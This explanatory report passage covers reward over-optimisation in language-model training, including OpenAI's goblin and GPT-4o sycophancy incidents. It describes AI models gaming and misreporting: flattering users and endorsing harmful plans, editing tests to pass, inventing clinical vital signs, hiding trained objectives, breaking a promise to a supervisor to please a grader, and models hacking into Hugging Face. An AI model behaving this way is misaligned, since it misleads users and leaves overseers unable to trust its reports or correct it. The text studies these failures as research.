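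After exploitation began, the trait usually spread quickly, but the fixed format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced this format only 66 per cent of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other traits. Wang and colleagues varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1 and found that a larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but hardly changed how fast the format spread afterwards. They attributed this to the difficulty of the format. GRPO's rescaling of rewards may also have contributed.

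All six runs that exploited the bonus ended with lower benchmark scores than training without it produced. On health questions, the policies that learned to use certain words or blessings still scored slightly higher than the untrained model, so the bias had prevented most of the possible improvement. The policy that learned to praise itself scored well below the untrained model.

### Have the 2022 findings held?

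The true reward also rises and then falls in experiments with current models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its grades, then used these judges to train three policies with GRPO. When the judges graded without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the top grade of 9 from the judge that trained them. The gold judge's grades showed that all of them were severely over-optimised by the end of training.

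A 2024 paper by Rafailov, Chittepu and others found the same inverted U in methods that train directly on preferences, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied online DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of the policy's own responses throughout training. The task was creative writing, and a 32-billion-parameter model acted as the gold judge. In one run, the policy's gold rating, on the Elo scale used for chess players, rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

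Dandapanthula and colleagues used DPO to train a model to write clinical notes for an automatic auditor that scored completeness. The auditor was biased because it gave credit for vital signs, such as blood pressure, even if the model had invented them. Although another model had already revised the auditor's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent over 128 updates. The completeness score went up, while the quality score from a stronger reference model fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

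Rubrics can produce the same divergence even when the judges apply them correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model trained with a medical rubric and a strong judge. Three leading models used the rubric to compare answers and preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

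Larger reward models have mostly helped too. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, true reward generally peaked higher and declined later with larger non-reasoning judges, but it still declined. Raychev and colleagues found gains even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, their best judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters. The pattern was less regular among judges that reasoned before answering, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outdid the 14-billion one. In both studies, a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers poorly predicted how well it would train a policy.

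Data is where later work has added most. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for it. Aouad and colleagues propose one, based on a model in which the gold scores of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the bell curve, since a policy that moves $K$ nats can raise its average by no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the early rise in proportion to $d$ that Gao and colleagues observed. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above the average. Beyond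 that point, moving further from the starting policy cannot help, because the data contains no more information about which responses are good.

They tested the second limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ clearly did not fit. Returns diminish fast, since $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. The law assumes that the labels come from the gold reward with at most random noise, so it does not cover labels with a systematic bias.

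The finding about policy size is less certain. When Raychev and colleagues used reasoning judges, the largest policy (8 billion parameters) peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the smaller ones only near the end of training, around step 460. This looks like larger policies exploiting the judge faster, which Gao and colleagues did not find in 2022. But Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, not at equal numbers of steps, so the results need not conflict. With judges that answered without reasoning, larger policies did better.

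Liu and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation, which is consistent with the 2022 result. Raychev and colleagues found that weakening the penalty raised the highest gold rating from 357 at $\beta=0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta=0.002$. By their smoothed estimates, even the policy trained at $\beta=0.002$ had moved less than 1 nat, so it was probably still on the rising part of the curve, where any constraint only holds back improvement. In one of their best-performing set-ups, 94 per cent of the stories opened with the same line, so a high gold rating did not guarantee varied writing.

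Current policies can also learn to fool the gold model, which Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 could not do. When Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that reasoned before grading, the gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers read the responses and found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of answering well, so the gold score alone would have wrongly suggested that these runs had avoided over-optimisation. The same strategy also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a policy built on a small Llama model won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons. The strategy appeared only when the training judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades, so those judges may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards.

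## What has an exploited bias looked like in deployed models?

A company that trains a commercial chatbot has no gold score to check it against, so it usually notices an odd behaviour first and then has to trace it back to the reward that caused it. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations. One began because ChatGPT mentioned goblins too often, and the other because an update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

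### The goblins

ChatGPT lets users choose its personality. One option, now retired, was "Nerdy", whose instructions described an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, as a side effect of training for this personality, the model began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to go on the list. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT turned out to have risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. That didn't look especially alarming at the time. (OpenAI gives only relative changes, and a rare word can become 175 per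 cent more common and still be rare.)

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, mentions were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had just picked up a fashion from the internet.

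This still didn't show that a reward was responsible, because an instruction to be playful might produce mentions of goblins by itself. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

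The 76.2 per cent figure is a share of datasets, so a dataset where the reward slightly favoured creature words counts as much as one where it strongly favoured them. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the average size of the preference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves. The Nerdy reward was meant to favour playful answers, which are probably more likely to mention goblins, so part of the preference may be for playfulness, as intended. Rescoring the same answers with the goblins edited out would separate the two effects, but OpenAI does not report doing this. Creature words could spread even if the reward favoured only playfulness, because training can also reinforce traits that merely accompany high scores.

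### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on any other prompt. But OpenAI found that the use of creature words grew by nearly the same proportion during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. If mentions tripled under Nerdy, they roughly tripled elsewhere too, from a much lower base.

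Shared parameters would explain this, because a training step that makes "goblin" more likely after one set of instructions can easily make it more likely after others. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training. Some other cause could have acted on both conditions and produced the parallel increases. A training run without the Nerdy reward would be a better test, but OpenAI does not describe one.

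The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded outputs happen to contain creature words. Those words become more common in the model's outputs, some of which end up in the fine-tuning data, and the model trained on them uses the words even more readily. The habit can then persist without the reward. If the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy for another round of reinforcement learning, a KL penalty would measure departure from a model that already overuses creature words.

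OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These examples could have fed a feedback loop, but the search doesn't show how much of the increase came through it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, then fell. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses out of the comparison. The reused data, the reward or both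 could be responsible, and OpenAI does not separate their effects.

Employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. This suppresses the habit without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

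### The flattering update

A year earlier, on 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI intended the update to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts about the episode.

OpenAI acknowledged in its longer second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In one case, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and it wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

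By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and chooses how much weight to give each one. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

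An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the old mix of rewards scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below an equally good frank one, and each of two changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.15. Flattery is still 0.05 points behind after either change alone, but leads by 0.1 after both. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of flattery by 0.14 under the old mix, by 0.61 with one change and by 2.7 with both. Anyone who tested the changes one at a time would see more flattery than under the old mix but less than in the reference policy, even though the two changes together push it above the reference level.

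It is less certain that this is what happened. OpenAI knows that it added the thumbs signal and that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic than the earlier, more balanced version. Its explanation of the cause is an inference, and it changed within a week. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it blamed several changes and said that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

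Neither post describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, or comparing the signal's scores for flattering and frank answers. The rollback reversed every change at once, so it didn't show which one caused the problem. The audit of the Nerdy reward provided more direct evidence than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o.

### Why the tests looked good

Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the evaluations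 used to approve launches tracked it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics for such tests, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of rating. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and the A/B test then shows an improvement. Laboratory experiments have the same problem when the gold model shares the proxy's biases.

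People seem to reward validation even when it does them no good. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments by Cheng and others with 2,405 participants. Those who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they rated the validating assistants more highly. The paper also reviews a study in which researchers fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often. Their scores on standard benchmarks held up, so such benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

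Another reason ordinary evaluations missed the goblins is that they grade answers one at a time. A reader may find a single "little goblin" charming, but it becomes annoying when it keeps appearing across answers. Neither these evaluations nor a reward model that scores one answer at a time can detect that repetition. Wu and colleagues therefore require repeated observations, either across comparable contexts or within a long conversation, before they call an expression a tic.

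Evaluators could have counted mentions of goblins from the start, but they had no reason to. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes more generally that evaluators can measure a new kind of undesired behaviour only if they know what to measure and build a test for it. Sycophancy, by contrast, was a known risk that OpenAI could have tested for before the launch. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

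### Intended and learned behaviour

| | Creature words | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | A playful style for users who chose Nerdy | A more intuitive and effective default personality |
| What training rewarded | Outputs with creature words, in most audited datasets | Thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and so probably agreement |
| What users saw | Goblins and gremlins in metaphors, with or without Nerdy | Flattery, and support for anger and impulsive plans |
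| How long it took | About four months from the first word count to Nerdy's retirement | Three days from the start of the rollout to recognition, four to the rollback |
| What ordinary evaluations registered | Nothing | Good results, apart from some uneasy testers |

The difference in speed probably owes more to how each behaviour arrived than to how closely OpenAI was watching. Sycophancy appeared in a single update that reached every user within two days, so anyone could compare the model with last week's, and OpenAI had a better version to return to. The goblin references built up over several generations. Each model seemed only a little odder than the one before, and by the time OpenAI understood the cause, the words were already in the data for the next model.

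The cases also differ in how clearly the true reward fell. Praising a reckless plan makes an answer worse by almost any standard, so the GPT-4o update looks like over-optimisation in the strict sense, although OpenAI published no curve of true reward over training. A creature metaphor barely changes the value of an answer, so it is doubtful that the goblin metaphors count as over-optimisation if we judge each answer separately. The term is fair if the designers also wanted the model to avoid telling the same person the same joke repeatedly.

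### The unknown role of the KL penalty

Neither account states whether OpenAI used a KL penalty, how strong any penalty was, or what KL divergence the policy reached. Without these details, readers can't tell from the size of a habit whether the bias was large or the penalty was weak.

A rise of 175 per cent makes a word 2.75 times as common. For a rare word, the odds of using it grow by almost exactly the same factor. An offset $b$ multiplies those odds by $e^{b/\beta}$, so

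$$\frac{b}{\beta}=\ln 2.75\approx 1.01$$

An idealised policy would therefore show this rise if the offset were about as large as $\beta$, whatever the size of either. This is only an illustration, because the real figure pools all of ChatGPT's responses and compares them before and after a launch, whereas the formula compares one policy with its own reference policy on one prompt. There is less data on the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI published no rate of sycophancy from before or after it.

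### Why these cases cannot show how common the problem is

Both accounts come from OpenAI. In each, users or staff noticed a conspicuous behaviour, and the company linked it to a reward, with varying confidence, and chose to publish. The public record therefore omits any bias that went unnoticed, was not linked to a reward, or was not disclosed. The word "goblin" is also unusually easy to search for. A reward that made answers slightly too cautious, or a fifth longer than necessary, would leave no such marker, and users might mistake the result for the model's natural style.

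Estimating how often biases get exploited would require auditing the rewards in a sample of training runs chosen without regard to their outcomes. Outsiders don't have access to such runs. They do have users' complaints, but Wu and colleagues, who examined models from eight developers, decline to turn these into rates because nobody knows the total number of conversations. They also found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

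Tests of reward models, such as those by Fein and colleagues, suggest that these models have many biases that a policy could exploit. But a bias in a reward model doesn't prove that a policy has exploited it, and Fein and colleagues call reward hacking only a "potential source" of the biases people observe in language models.

Audits of real conversations come closer to measuring a rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which covers most of the goblin episode. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about using tools, and searched for new kinds of misalignment. None of the 20 categories covered verbal habits, and even if one had, the frequency of a behaviour would not show which reward produced it.

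Auditors can also start from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to look for something the assistant had done to cause it. In one conversation, the assistant ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight turns in a row, until the user asked it to stop. A reward that favoured such offers could produce this habit, but so could imitation of example answers, and Sheahan does not trace it to either. The method is poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because users who enjoy flattery may show no sign that anything is wrong.

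## Does the policy learn one favoured behaviour, or learn to please the reward model?

A policy that puts everything in bullets may just have a habit of writing lists. It may instead have learned to write whatever it expects the grader (a reward model, test suite or other automatic scorer) to score highly, which is currently lists. If a policy of each kind gives the same responses to the training prompts, both earn the same scores and have the same KL divergence, so the training objective doesn't favour either.

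The two kinds of policy behave differently when the grader changes. Suppose developers remove the half-point offset that favours lists, and the policy learns of this from a document. A policy that aims at the grader's approval can stop writing lists at once, while one that has learned a habit of writing them will continue until further training weakens the habit.

The two kinds of policy may also behave differently when they are told about a new bias. Suppose the policy reads that graders like answers to end with a question. If it has only learned to write lists, it has no reason to change its answers. If it has learned to seek approval, it may start ending them with questions, even though it was never rewarded for doing so. It can also skip the trial and error that delayed exploitation in the experiments with a 0.5 bonus.

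Researchers call this aim at the grader's approval *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a coding model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers faking a test result, then solves the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the fake.

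How widely a behaviour spreads doesn't settle whether the policy learned that one behaviour or learned to please the reward model. In OpenAI's case, creature words such as "goblin" also appeared outside the Nerdy setting that rewarded them, which looks more like a learned habit that spread. A policy that tracked the grader accurately would have used those words only in the Nerdy setting.

### A model taught to exploit biases in general

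Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a reward-seeking model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe the original training and repeat the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as higher scores for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places, or film recommendations at the end of an answer. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it confess.

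The second stage left out five of the biases. The model had read about these five but had never been rewarded for exploiting them, so if it had learned only rewarded habits, it would have no habit of exploiting them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the original work showed models taught what reward models prefer then behave accordingly.

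Four teams of people then investigated the model in an "auditing game", and Anthropic later used methods from the exercise to audit its production models. Ordinary questioning revealed little because the model had been trained to deny its objective, but some indirect approaches worked better. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about reward-model biases when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4 per cent did when it continued a passage about "the assistant" in the third person.

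In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored each one based on how many relevant biases it exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They held out five of the 51 biases and discarded any example in which one of those five was relevant or appeared anyway. Afterwards they wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, the five held-out ones and five from training. DPO had increased exploitation of both the held-out biases and the trained ones.

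Fine-tuning the model on the high-scoring responses alone did not generalise to the held-out biases. This model and the DPO model had read the same documents, so knowing about a bias was not enough to make the model exploit it. A plausible reason is that the DPO pairs covered 46 unrelated biases, and the better responses had little in common except that a reward model would have scored them higher than the worse ones. Training on the better responses alone doesn't highlight that difference.

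Before the final stage, a user asked the model why it had given a probability as odds as well as a percentage, and why it had added some documentaries. It replied that reward models prefer these things, and cited the invented Oxford study from its training documents. When asked the same question after the final stage, it said that it found the odds format helpful.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. One feature was active when the model inserted a country's population, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also when it processed the documents that described the biases. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism, though a feature can be active during a behaviour without causing it. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry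 and technology, and to some text about machine learning.

These models show that a policy can learn to please reward models in general. They are much weaker evidence about what ordinary training does, because their developers first gave them a description of what the reward model favours. That description may itself affect how the models behave. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that discuss its tendency to hack rewards, without demonstrating it, can make the model hack more or less.

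### Measuring whom a model follows

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, reversed the order. They took models that had already been through reinforcement learning, changed what those models believed about the grader, and checked whether behaviour followed. ("Believed" here means that the model had absorbed the information and acted on it.)

Højmark and colleagues taught the models the grader's preference by fine-tuning them on synthetic memos, articles and transcripts that treated it as an established fact. They chose this over stating the preference in the prompt because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test and give whichever answer they think the testers want. Prompts can still sometimes be very revealing. When asked for a random odd number, one late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model answered 4 after noticing stray text indicating that a grader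 rewarded even numbers.

It is hard to tell from a single planted preference why a model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model learns that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts using them in place of loops. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users probably like them too. In early trials, the researchers tested a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When its documents included the claim that European law required comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and used comprehensions.

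The remedy is to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a certain style and that another authority, such as users, wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. Let $p_1$ be the share of the first copy's responses that use this style, and $p_2$ the share of the second copy's. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

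A model with a fixed habit behaves the same in both copies and scores zero. A model that follows the grader scores above zero, and one that follows users scores below zero. Both copies receive text about both styles, so familiarity alone would not produce a gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They chose three coding style choices with no right answer (comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways to handle errors) and four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law). They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint to cover every combination. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning went on, whichever authority it was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively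 little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other main sets.

The promise-keeping task also gave the most worrying result. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then reaches a point where it can't finish the job without it. In the synthetic documents, either the grader rewards finishing the job and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

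| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one late transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?", and decided to make the promise and break it. A second task, about falsifying regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

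The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to this 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing the job changed little. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour a great deal. Perhaps it had already been acting as if finishing the job mattered most.

### Does one hack lead to a wider interest in the grader?

Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provide a more direct test of the distinction. Redwood trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, and both learned to pass by editing the tests. The training also made them give more weight to a grader's preferences about loops, which should not have happened if they had learned only to edit tests.

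For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions in short Python problems rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood independently had the impression that the gpt-oss model had absorbed its training more deeply. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that, in fine-tuning experiments, gpt-oss models generalised a propensity to hack across coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

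To test the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. The measure identified the right authority for all three on short Python problems, but on the other three sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the synthetic documents could also have made the grader more persuasive than users. Such a flaw in the documents would distort the size of the gap at any one checkpoint, but would not easily explain why the gap grows between checkpoints given the same documents.

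### The attempt on Olmo 3

The o3 result comes from one training run, and outsiders cannot repeat it because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. Ai2 publishes checkpoints of its open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 during the ARENA 9.0 course and did not find the effect.

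Olmo 3 differs from o3 in several ways that could matter. It is probably much smaller, with 7 and 32 billion parameter versions according to the model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL-Zero Math*, and it has probably had far less reinforcement learning. It also goes through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before RLVR, whereas Højmark and colleagues compared early and late points within a single reinforcement learning run. The fine-tuning method may have differed too, since vigji released adapters (small sets of added weights), while the o3 study updated all the weights. But a large gap appeared in gpt-oss-120b even with adapters, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

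RLVR does change how Olmo 3 reasons about being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* describes two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR, and the longer-trained one mentions roughly twice as often that it may be under evaluation. This is compatible with vigji's result, because a model can reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader rewards, as the OpenAI summary of the o3 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, points out.

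A null result with this method is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the planted beliefs reliably affected behaviour, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model may mean only that the recipe failed. So the Olmo result is weak evidence that RLVR doesn't make small open models seek reward, and better evidence that we can't yet assume the o3 finding holds for every model.

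Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, goes beyond its data and considers current models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of reward. But a general determination to finish the task by any means might have led to the same break-in, and the two motives are difficult to separate when finishing the task earns the reward. The contrastive method can separate them in principle, since a model that aims only to produce working code has no reason to prefer the quotation marks the grader favours.

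Højmark and colleagues cite some support from another laboratory, Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from harder ones, and increasingly so as training proceeds. When Anthropic steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is causal evidence that the representation matters, but it doesn't show whether the model would side with the grader against its users.

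None of these experiments trained a policy against an ordinary preference-based reward model with a known bias and then tested whether the policy would exploit a different one. If a policy favours lists or long answers, habit remains the simpler explanation, because the policy can learn a habit from scores alone. This explanation is weaker when the model has already read about reward-model biases. Much of the research on real biases is public, so ordinary training data may already contain the kind of information that Anthropic had to invent.

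## Why does a KL penalty not by itself prevent exploitation?

The KL penalty penalises a policy for giving responses that the reference policy would rarely have given. It doesn't depend on the quality of those responses, so a harmful habit is penalised exactly as much as an equally rare useful one. The penalty is often small enough that the extra reward from a modest bias in the reward model exceeds it.

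### The price of a habit

Suppose a trait appears in a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses and in a share $q$ of the trained policy's. The KL divergence is then at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The policy pays only this minimum if it changes nothing else, so that responses with the trait keep their relative frequencies, and so do responses without it. For a trait that rises from 0.1 to 20 per cent, the minimum is

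$$0.2\,\ln 200+0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.999}\approx 1.06-0.18=0.88\text{ nats}$$

Best-of-1000 sampling has a KL divergence of $\ln 1000-0.999$, or about 5.9 nats. A policy allowed that much divergence could instead acquire six unrelated habits of this kind. Reinforcement learning often produces a larger divergence.

At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty for one such habit is $0.05\times0.88$, or 0.044 points. Producing the habit requires raising the odds of the trait from 1 to 999 to 1 to 4, a factor of about 250. A reward offset $b$ multiplies the odds by $e^{b/\beta}$, so the offset needed is $0.05\times\ln 250$, or about 0.28. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an error of that size makes an even choice look like a 57 per cent preference.

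A KL penalty makes it harder to increase behaviour that is rare under the reference policy, whether or not that behaviour is harmful. If the reference policy flatters the user in one answer out of twenty, raising that to one in five adds 0.14 nats to the KL divergence. If it checks its arithmetic in one answer out of a thousand, raising that to one in five adds 0.88 nats, about six times as much.

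### One brake for good and bad changes

Developers could raise $\beta$ until the bias has little effect, but the same $\beta$ applies to everything else the policy might learn. Take three unrelated traits. A large improvement is worth 1 point and a small one 0.25 points, and each appears in 10 per cent of the reference policy's answers. A worthless habit appears in 1 per cent, and the reward model overrates it by 0.5 points. The best policy then shows each trait this often:

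| $\beta$ | Large improvement | Small improvement | Worthless habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 23% | 7% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 58% | 60% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 94% | 99.6% |

At $\beta=0.25$ the penalty works rather well, because the policy gains most of the large improvement and little of the habit. But the small improvement has barely become more common, and any $\beta$ small enough to make it common makes the habit common too. The penalty can hold back a habit more than an improvement only if the habit earns less reward or starts out rarer.

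Some of the clearest evidence of this trade-off comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either a rule that checked the answer or a language-model judge. These are the shares of test problems the models solved:

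| Model and grader | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the reliable grader, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and barely affected the larger model's. With the judge, it helped both models and kept the larger model's accuracy from collapsing. Without regularisation, the models learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. Stopping early might have given some of the same benefit, since the smaller model's true accuracy peaked early in the unpenalised run. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune $\beta$ for these experiments.

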